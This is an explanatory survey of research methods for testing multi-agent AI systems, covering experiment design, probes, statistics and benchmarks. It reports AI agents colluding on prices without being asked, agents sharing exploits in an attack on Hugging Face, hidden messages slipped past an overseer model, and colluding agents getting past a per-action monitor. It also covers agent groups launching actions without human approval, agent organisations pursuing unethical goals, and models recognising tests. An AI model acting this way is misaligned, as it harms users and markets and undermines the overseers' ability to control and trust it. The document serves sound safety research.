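# Empirical, interpretability and robustness methods for systems of many interacting AI agents

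## Why groups of AI agents need their own tests

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, memory or messages. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that affect one another through messages, markets, or shared resources such as files. Developers mostly test their models one at a time, but a group can fail in ways that tests of its members do not show. Researchers study these failures by running experiments on whole groups, examining the numbers that the models compute internally, and deliberately stressing the system.

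Most current agents build on large language models, neural networks that read and produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide for the Australian government, divides such an agent into the model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services. The model can therefore work in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. A chatbot that answers a single question has no such loop. Words like "plan" and "collude" describe patterns in these systems' behaviour and don't imply human-like intent.

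*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a software team made up of AI agents. One agent, the project manager, receives a product description, splits the job into sub-tasks and assigns them to coding agents by ticket. The coding agents work at the same time in one shared codebase, and each asks another coding agent to approve its finished work. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send information to which others. In this team, the manager sends tickets to the coders, and the coders send approval requests to each other. Agents also influence each other through the codebase, because an agent that edits a file changes what the others will later read. A run is one complete execution, from product description to finished program.

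Developers build such teams because the teams are effective. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites an internal test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a multi-agent research system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% but used 3.75 times as much text. At the time, engineers mostly wrote the agents' roles by hand. Developers have since begun to train models to work as subagents under a lead agent, so the way agents behave in groups now comes partly from training.

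### Coordination, collusion and cascades

Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that arises from agents' interaction without being specified in their instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum and were all given the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, though nobody had assigned specialities. Similar behaviour alone is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and started together named a branch of their code "mvp-game-loop", which their shared model and situation are enough to explain. When such similarity makes many agents fail in the same way, the result is a correlated failure, which can happen without any agent influencing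 another.

Collusion is coordination by some agents that harms others or defeats the operator's purpose. Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight seller agents, which all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This collusion was emergent, meaning that nobody had asked for it. Collusion is instructed when an experimenter orders agents to conspire, and a result about one kind may not hold for the other.

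A cascading failure does not require agents to share an aim, because it spreads when one agent's faulty output becomes another's input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in varying styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about today's agents, but the mechanism does not depend on the model.

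Real incidents can combine all of this. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face exchanged exploits on an improvised message board, and how one of them cited the other agents' conduct as a reason to continue.

### Three families of methods

Empirical methods experiment on the group as a whole. The researcher changes one feature, runs the system many times and compares the outcomes. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two copies then had to clear a path together. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. Each copy was following its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone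 on its driving would not have revealed the problem.

Interpretability methods examine a model's internals, such as its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from these activations, such as whether an agent is currently colluding. These methods are useful because the visible text may hide important information. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and others in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an overseer model 26% of the time.

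A probe gives each case a score, and there are two common ways to judge those scores. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of real cases the probe catches when only a set share of harmless cases, such as 1%, may raise an alarm. The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose a probe scores every collusive run above 90% of the harmless runs but below the other 10%. Its AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold that flags only 1% of harmless runs is higher than every collusive run's score, so its recall is zero. Recall at a low false-alarm rate should matter far more to an operator who watches thousands of mostly harmless runs a day.

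Robustness methods stress the system until it fails. The basic technique is fault injection, which means deliberately inserting an error or a faulty agent to see how the system responds. In the coding team, a researcher might plant a bug in one agent's work and record whether the approving agent catches it and, if not, how far it spreads.

### Where the programme came from

Most of the concepts for studying groups of AI agents come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on others' choices. Research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in one environment, demonstrated some of these concepts. For example, simple pricing algorithms learned to collude in simulated markets although nobody had programmed them to. The methods, such as probes, safety test sets and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses),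 matured instead in research on single language models.

Hammond and colleagues gave reasons for joining the two. Their report sorts failures by what the agents want and what the operator wants from them. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, as in the driving experiment. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when the operator wanted them to compete. The report lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely, from private information to security weaknesses. One of these, network effects, includes both cascades and correlated failures. The report calls for testing models in groups, adversarial testing of several agents at once, and interpretability tools that could help detect collusion.

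Developers have been slow to respond, at least in public. In August 2026 Anderson could find only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in system cards (the safety documents released with new models): a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena, and some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5.

### Does safety carry over from the members to the group?

Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe as a group, so certifying each model once is not enough to let customers combine them freely. The clearest argument for this concerns corrigibility, the property that an agent allows people to oversee it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible.

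Their starting point is an older game with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting brings a benefit u to both agent and human, and switching off brings zero. The agent does not know u. It has a bell-curve belief about it, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human does know u but makes mistakes, and a number β measures how erratic the human is. An agent counts as corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative. With these beliefs, that is true exactly when

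|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

An unsure agent gains by asking. A confident agent with an erratic supervisor expects to do better by deciding alone.

Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. With σ and β set to 1, the threshold is 0.5. Each agent expects a benefit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other's. If the other agent is off, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching is worth 0.48, so each agent waits, which makes both corrigible.

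If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and the joint benefit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent values waiting at −0.18 and launching at −0.10, so it launches too. It values waiting less because waiting lets the manager run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to be a serious mistake. If the first agent launches, the second values launching at 0.10 and waiting at 0.03, so it also launches. Both agents launching is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices where neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

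The example does not depend on the slim margin between 0.49 and 0.48, or on each agent being at the edge of the threshold. Once the other agent acts, the same threshold applies to the agent's marginal contribution, which is the joint benefit minus what the other campaign would bring by itself. With the 40/60 split, a double launch is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects more than 0.3 from its own campaign and an equal loss from the other's. The 0.3 figure is well inside the range in which each agent would wait if it were alone.

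Corrigibility does carry over in one case, when the joint benefit is the sum u₁ + u₂. The other agent's contribution then cancels out of every comparison, so a group of any size is corrigible exactly when all its members are. Small departures from the sum can break this. For example, a fixed bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns takes an agent whose μ is 0.4 to 0.55, which exceeds the threshold.

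The agents in this model choose simultaneously, cannot talk and never revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication or turn-taking could improve or worsen the outcome. So the theorem shows only that we can't, in general, infer how a group will behave from its individual members. It doesn't estimate how often real agents would go wrong.

That requires experiments, and the most direct are by Shen and colleagues. They gave the same model the same job twice, once alone and once as an organisation of agents with different roles. Ten of their 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy, whose agents email one another and write a business proposal. The scenarios come from American enforcement cases. In one, a client wants higher profits at a regional bank. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued that goal through discriminatory lending, and it settled for $355 million. The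 other two tasks went to the software team. One involves a news recommender that gains views by promoting misinformation, and the other involves a hospital policy that saves money by leaving sepsis untreated.

With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. The measures of ethics were narrow. A language model scored the proposals on adherence to the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude, and the software was judged by the share of misinformation it recommended or of sepsis cases it missed. In the consultancy, the gap was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

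Refusals explain part of this gap, because a single agent refused the job more often and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal found the same pattern, with average scores of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also sampled 90 variants of the organisation and found that the effect did not depend strongly on how they arranged it.

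Shen and colleagues identify two reasons why the same model behaves worse in a group. First, splitting a task narrows each agent's view. An agent that only prepares financial projections does not consider whom the plan would hurt, and a constraint that nobody writes into a sub-task tends to be lost. Second, objections do not spread through the group. When consultancy agents raised ethical concerns, other agents ignored their emails and then left them off later messages. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved another agent's strategy for maximising misinformation. These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading transcripts, which is weaker evidence than the scores.

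### Would better models solve the problem?

The problem may have come from the individual agents, since Opus 4.1 was imperfectly aligned and a better model might make a better organisation. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with the model's successor, Opus 4.5. The table shows how far organisations scored below single agents on ethics, with all scores scaled from 0 to 1.

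| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The upgrade nearly closed the gap in two settings. In the third, the gap did not change, but the optimists still have a point because single agents and organisations both improved by 0.213, enough to lift the new organisations slightly above the old single agent. The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, partly because its ethics scores were low even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often could not format the emails the organisation relied on.

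Newer models strengthen the optimists' case. Anthropic told three copies of one model to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling any copy about the others. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the rest or with no settlement. With the later Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge" from greater intelligence or individual alignment. That conclusion is too strong for these results, although the experiment cannot separate the effects of better alignment from those of greater general ability, since newer models tend to have both.

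Better groups still fall short of what their members can do. In another Anthropic test, four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision and had to pool it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the evidence scored close to 100%.

Improving the alignment of individual agents cannot remove every conflict between them. Hammond and colleagues call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. If two clients want incompatible things, their agents will have conflicting goals even if both are perfectly aligned. The agents in the translation experiment were in this position, and following their instructions more faithfully would not have settled which language to use.

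Groups are not always worse than their members, and better models often make better groups, but a model's score when it works alone is a poor guide to how much better the group will be. When Opus 4.5 was tested as a single agent, its ethics score rose by 0.213 in news recommendation and by a statistically insignificant 0.066 in consultancy. For organisations of agents, the score rose by 0.213 in news recommendation and 0.504 in consultancy.

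## Designing experiments on groups of agents

To test a group of agents, the researcher first defines the group-level outcome precisely enough that every run yields a number or a yes-or-no answer. They then choose an environment, decide what to vary, pick baselines, set the number of runs, and register the analysis before seeing any results.

"Do the agents collude?" is too vague to serve as an outcome. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, turned it into a number for a simulated market in which four language models set prices for 200 periods without communicating. The collusion index is

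Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit at the competitive equilibrium, and π_M is what each firm would earn if all four priced like a single monopolist. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. Even an outcome this exact can mislead. By this index, markets of GPT-5-nano agents showed no collusion, but their prices had actually drifted above the monopoly level and driven customers away. Lee's separate price index shows the difference.

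### Choosing an environment

Researchers usually have to give up some control to get more realism, and realistic environments tend to cost more.

| Environment | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Very high: fixed choices, known payoffs | Low | Very low |
| Simulated market | High: competitive and monopoly prices can be calculated | Moderate | Low |
| Shared codebase | Moderate: software tests check the result, but agents can interfere in many ways | High | High |
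| Open-ended world | Low: often no correct result to compare with | Varies | Often high |

A matrix game is a table of payoffs for every combination of the players' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. These games cost so little to run that *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) draws on 20,000 agent-games. By contrast, in *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) paid about $41 for 50 runs of a task in which agents fix four bugs in one codebase.

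Allocation problems are a useful compromise. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had agents share out hospital patients, software tasks or meeting slots. The researchers know the best possible total reward, so they can measure how far a group falls short of it without asking a language model to judge. All the experiments together cost about $2,000.

### Deciding what varies

The main variables in an experiment on a group of agents are the model, the prompt, the number of agents, the topology, what each agent remembers, and the channels for messages. A comparison isolates the effect of one variable only if the others stay fixed, which is hard to arrange. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel and compared the outcome with a control in which everyone used one public channel. As they acknowledge, the secret channel added capacity to communicate as well as secrecy,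 so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. A control with an extra public channel would separate them better.

Experiments need to test several group sizes, because the effect of size is often not linear. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient pricing agents ended up 36% above the competitive benchmark, four ended up 11% above it, and five ended up 3% above it. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), where agents built software together, each agent used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in groups of about eight, and more in smaller and larger groups.

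Varying every factor at once quickly requires an impractical number of runs. Four models, three group sizes, three topologies and two memory settings make 72 conditions, or 1,440 runs at 20 runs per condition. Most experiments should vary one or two factors and report the fixed values of the rest, since the result may hold only at those values.

### Baselines that isolate the effect of the group

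If a group does better or worse than one agent, the cause may be extra computation, dividing the job, or what the agents told each other. Comparing the group with a single agent given the same token budget tests whether extra computation is the cause. Anthropic's multi-agent research system used far more tokens than the single agent it outperformed, so that result can't show whether teamwork helped.

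*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of group, giving each the same token budget for reasoning about questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the lowest, 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela argue that messages between agents can't carry more information about the answer than the material they are derived from, which a single agent could read in full. This argument assumes that the single agent uses everything it reads, so a group may still do better when the material is long or noisy. The results also come from older models and may not hold for current ones.

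The number of tokens a model uses may also differ from the budget the researcher sets. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini 2.5 agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below its limit, while groups produced more because they called the model several times. Researchers should therefore compare how many tokens each system actually used.

Including independent agents, which work in parallel and can't communicate, lets an experiment separate the effect of splitting a job from the effect of communication. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared independent agents with single agents and three kinds of communicating group, using matched computation. On a financial analysis test, the best communicating group beat the single agent by 80.8% and independent agents beat it by 57%, so most of the gain didn't require communication. On a planning test,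 independent agents did 70% worse than the single agent and communicating groups did 39% to 50% worse, so splitting the job reduced performance and communication recovered some of the loss.

The third baseline is the same group with its messages removed or shuffled. Removing messages shows whether communication matters, but it also leaves each agent with less text to process. Shuffling avoids this problem by replacing the messages with real ones from other runs of the same task. These have a similar length and style but don't match the current situation. If the agents still coordinate, the content of their messages is probably not the reason. If they no longer coordinate, the researcher should check whether the mismatched messages confused them.

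*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) shows how much a good baseline can change the interpretation of an experiment. Eight copies of a Qwen3 model read short briefs about a budget, discussed it in pairs for 30 rounds, and answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted by 0.92 points more than those of copies that read the same briefs but never talked, a clear effect. But agents that reasoned privately for the same number of model calls shifted by 0.69 points, about three-quarters as much. The remaining 0.23 points, which conversation with others might have added, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second scenario gave almost the same split.

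### Counting runs, not agents

Agents in one run read each other's messages and share a history, so they are not independent observations. If one agent's early mistake misleads 44 others, the researcher has seen one event, and counting it as 45 independent events is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one network simulation, which are one experimental unit observed a million times.

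The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much agents in the same run resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. For m agents per run, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective sample size. Suppose a researcher runs a group of 45 agents 20 times, which gives 900 agents. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 44 × 0.3 = 14.2, so the effective sample is only about 63. An analysis that treats all 900 as independent would report margins of error almost four times too small.

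Adding agents to each run would raise the effective sample size from 63 to at most 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Doubling the number of runs would raise it to about 127.

Measured correlations are often lower than 0.3. Zheng and colleagues estimated values from −0.08 to 0.13, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives 0.08 to 0.16 for agents' sessions within the same code repository. Even at 0.13, the 900 agents would be equivalent to only about 134 independent ones. These figures apply to properties of individual agents, such as whether each one lied. If the outcome belongs to the group, such as whether a cartel formed, there are 20 observations whatever the correlation.

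The simplest sound analysis reduces each run to one number and compares those numbers. A researcher who needs agent-level detail can use a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole runs and then agents within them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes this method, but most of its tests had only one run per condition, so the bootstrap resampled only agents. The resulting intervals can't account for variation between runs.

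The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With three runs per condition, an exact two-sided test that compares all ways of relabelling the runs cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the effect. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four runs per condition. Recent experiments often use 20 to 30 runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), for example, uses 30 simulations of an online forum. Even 50 runs can leave wide uncertainty, as in Hagag and colleagues' tests, where a 30% attack success rate had a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 44%.

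Detecting rare failures takes far more runs than detecting common ones. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A system with no failures in 60 runs could still have a failure rate of about 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure.

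### Registering the analysis

Group experiments produce many possible outcomes, and some will look significant by chance. Zheng and colleagues measured conformity and consistency of wording as well as answers to a personality questionnaire. Interaction affected both of the first two in one scenario and neither in the other, so a researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could report either an effect or no effect. They named the questionnaire as their main outcome in the paper but didn't register that choice externally. They did fix the design of the private-reasoning control before examining its results.

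A registered plan is a dated document in which the researcher specifies the main outcome, the comparison, the number of runs and the statistical test. The researcher should also specify how they will treat refusals and broken runs. This choice can matter as much as the choice of test. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy experiment, leaving out refusals noticeably narrowed the ethics gap.

### Test frameworks

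Shared frameworks save researchers from building a new environment for each experiment, and they make results easier to compare. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, tested game-playing agents with unfamiliar partners. Concordia later offered simulated social worlds for language models, in which a "game master" program determines the results of the agents' actions. Hagag and colleagues note that Concordia is designed for social simulation, not for agents that use tools, and includes no security tests.

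The Orbit framework extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models. Researchers specify an experiment in six layers: the setup (agents, topology and memory), the scenario, the attack, the defence, the order of execution, and the scoring. They can change one layer without altering the others. The scenarios cover web browsing, coding, desktop use, customer service and allocation problems. The experiments pair each attack condition with a harmless one, so they also measure how much a defence impairs ordinary work.

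In one comparison, a monitor that checked each action cut a compromised coding agent's success at planting a security flaw from 72% to 12%. It did not reduce the success rate of two colluding agents, which stayed at 30%, because each agent's edits could look harmless alone. When the colluding agents were allocating software tasks instead, they gained no measurable advantage even without a defence, so a reassuring result in one environment is weak evidence about another.

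Orbit's attacks follow fixed templates, so its defences probably look stronger than they would against an attacker who adapts. It also assumes that agents take turns and send discrete messages, which excludes systems that communicate continuously.

### Results that hinge on wording

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same strategic persona. Averaged over 30 runs, the agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt presented the persona in a plain format and 23.0% of the time when it used a descriptive format.

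Testing the prompt on one agent would have understated the effect of the format change on GPT-5.2. The change shifted the model's cooperation by 27 percentage points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points when two agents played each other. Interaction also amplified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but weakened it for DeepSeek-v3.2.

Some prompt rewordings are harmless. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found no credible effect from replacing "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now". In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a Llama model produced some work in 53% of runs with the original wording and in 80% to 100% after rewording, but each model kept the same broad type of outcome. Broad patterns may therefore hold even when exact rates change.

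Researchers can check whether a result depends on the prompt's wording by writing several versions of the prompt, running the whole group on each, and reporting the range of results. The versions must mean the same thing. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, cooperation varied with the language of the prompt, but the Arabic and Chinese versions also described payoffs as penalties while telling agents to maximise a reward, so the difference may come from that wording.

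### Models that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it.

Evidence on whether agents behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed, and the most direct evidence comes from single agents that control robots. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a blatantly dangerous request could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, the model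 called the scenario a simulated evaluation and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

A basic check is to have a separate model read every agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as *Trilemma* (2026) does, and then compare runs with and without those signs. One agent's remark can influence the others, so the whole run should be labelled if any agent voices suspicion. This check finds only suspicion that agents put into words, which *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as a lower bound. A stronger check is to replace cues that suggest a test, such as obviously fictional names and unrealistic files, and see whether the outcome changes. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their scenarios realistic but did not measure whether their agents recognised the test.

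### Groups made of one model

Many experiments use groups of copies of one model, which tend to fail alike, whereas real agents may come from competing companies. Lee tested whether the mix of models matters by running 11 combinations of four inexpensive models 20 times each. In markets made up entirely of Claude agents, the agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that AI sellers collude readily or that they don't collude at all, depending on the model.

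Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Overall, mixed markets did not differ significantly from single-model ones, although the market with one agent from each company was less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than their members' single-model markets, while markets that included Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, were less collusive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that collusion broke down entirely in a more extreme mixture, where language models competed with Q-learning agents, which are simple programs that learn prices by trial and error.

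To measure the effect of mixing models, researchers can run a group of copies of each model and then several mixed groups. The fair comparison for a mixed group is the average result of the single-model groups for the models it contains. Comparing it with only one of those groups would confuse the effect of mixing models with the effect of replacing one model by another.

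## Measuring emergent coordination

Researchers can test whether agents act as a group or merely in parallel by comparing what different groups produce, tracing which agents used each other's work, or calculating how well the agents' joint behaviour predicts what happens next. These methods detect coordination of any kind but don't show whether it is harmful.

### What the group produces

In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, 45 agents with a shared forum, all running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities over 27 million tokens. Independent agents on the same model found 21 over 6.5 million. The agents with the forum found about 9.9 per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, which at first looks like strong evidence for teamwork.

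But the two sets of agents had different jobs. Anthropic told the independent agents to search the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the group's finds lay elsewhere. If only the core directories count, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. (This may undersell the group, because the 27 million tokens include those it spent on other directories.)

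Only 12 vulnerabilities were found in both searches, so the group searched differently. The forum may not be the reason, since agents in the group could also look wherever they expected to find the most vulnerabilities. Comparing the group with independent agents that had the same freedom would separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

Small gains from coordination may be noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks under three set-ups, which differed only in whether and how agents used a shared record of earlier failures. On the first attempt at each task the record was empty, so the set-ups were equivalent. Two still differed by 18 percentage points, with a corrected p-value of 0.012. In a repeat with a new random seed, the gap was 3 points in the other direction.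 Seven of the ten recent coordination designs they reviewed had reported gains below this noise level, though the level is specific to one model and one benchmark. They recommend measuring the noise first, then comparing designs only on attempts where the shared record contains something.

In Anthropic's second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the common code through pull requests, and Anthropic measured the fraction of these that the group had merged into the main version by the end. It also measured code sharing, which for one agent and one file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average of these proportions, weighting each file by the proportion the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8)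 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs because they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all of every file it touched, so its changes had little to conflict with. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents are avoiding each other. Dividing up the files may also be sensible coordination, but neither the merge rate nor the level of code sharing can distinguish an agreed division from agents ignoring each other. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

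Neither measure reflects the quality of the games, which were all bad. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed one agent as CEO made little difference.

### Who used whose work

A more direct approach is to record the agents' contacts during the run. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) represents 1,902 runs of Sonnet 4.6 coding teams as networks in which agents and files are nodes and every message, file write and file read is a timestamped link. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 of its seven teammates when each agent held part of one specification, and with 3.0 when each owned steps in a processing chain. Naming one agent the coordinator in its prompt did not create a communication hub on either task.

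Such counts need checking against what the links contain. In one condition, teams of eight read files 38.8 times per run, but only about 15 of those reads were of the team's own work. In most of the others, agents opened the reference solution, the hidden tests or files from other runs. Frequent communication also doesn't guarantee agreement. On an eight-step invoice calculation with one agent per step, all ten runs failed because the agents didn't agree on whether to round at each step or once at the end, although they had discussed rounding in every run. The counts also vary between batches. For the shared specification, two batches with the same prompts and model gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size.

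Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity with a task that no agent can solve alone. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic problem and a storage space that seemed to be its own. All four shared one store, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one run, the first agent could work out 34 and the second 39, but both had to submit the product, 1,326.

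Both agents submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built from a written protocol. When each agent's store was actually private and everything else was unchanged, success fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. The agents were therefore coordinating through the shared store. Showing that a particular message changed another agent's action requires a more targeted intervention.

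Abrahamsson and colleagues also counted how often an agent read an entry that another agent had written, but this count is less reliable. In the same run, the other two agents were working on unrelated problems but both saved their results as "eighth_term". One of them wrote 52, read back 77, noted that the stored value was wrong, and submitted 52. The count includes this name clash as a cross-agent read.

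The behaviour also depended on an ordinary reminder in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". GPT-6 Astra made cross-agent reads in 50 of 50 runs with the reminder and in 1 of 50 without it.

### Mutual information and synergy

Most real tasks don't split so neatly into halves, so some researchers use a more general measure from information theory. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

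I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values. The result is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and it is 0 when X and Y are independent. The time-delayed form, I(X_t; Y_{t+ℓ}), compares X now with Y ℓ steps later. It measures how well X predicts the later value of Y, but a high value does not prove that X causes Y.

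Two agents' information about an outcome Y can be of several kinds. It is redundant if either agent's behaviour alone would reveal it, unique if only one agent's would, and synergistic if it takes both together. These parts add up as follows:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

The exclusive-or rule, which requires exactly one of two conditions to hold, gives pure synergy. An example is a search in which two agents each pick file A or file B at random and succeed only if they pick different files.

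| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Failure |
| A | B | Success |
| B | A | Success |
| B | B | Failure |

All four rows are equally likely. If we know only that agent 1 picked A, the odds of success are still even, so agent 1's choice carries 0 bits about the outcome, and so does agent 2's. Together, the two choices determine the outcome, so they carry 1 bit. Since neither choice alone carries any information about the outcome, the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergy.

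These agents chose at random and never communicated, so the synergy comes entirely from the rule for success. Synergy about an outcome therefore does not, alone, show that agents coordinate, which is one reason to examine how their behaviour develops over time.

### The guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applies these ideas to a game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they know neither the size of the group nor the others' guesses. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten agents with identical strategies overshoot and undershoot together, and their total is always a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target like 237. To succeed, the agents generally have to behave differently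 from one another.

The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. A second version also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. A third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Riedl ran 200 groups with each version.

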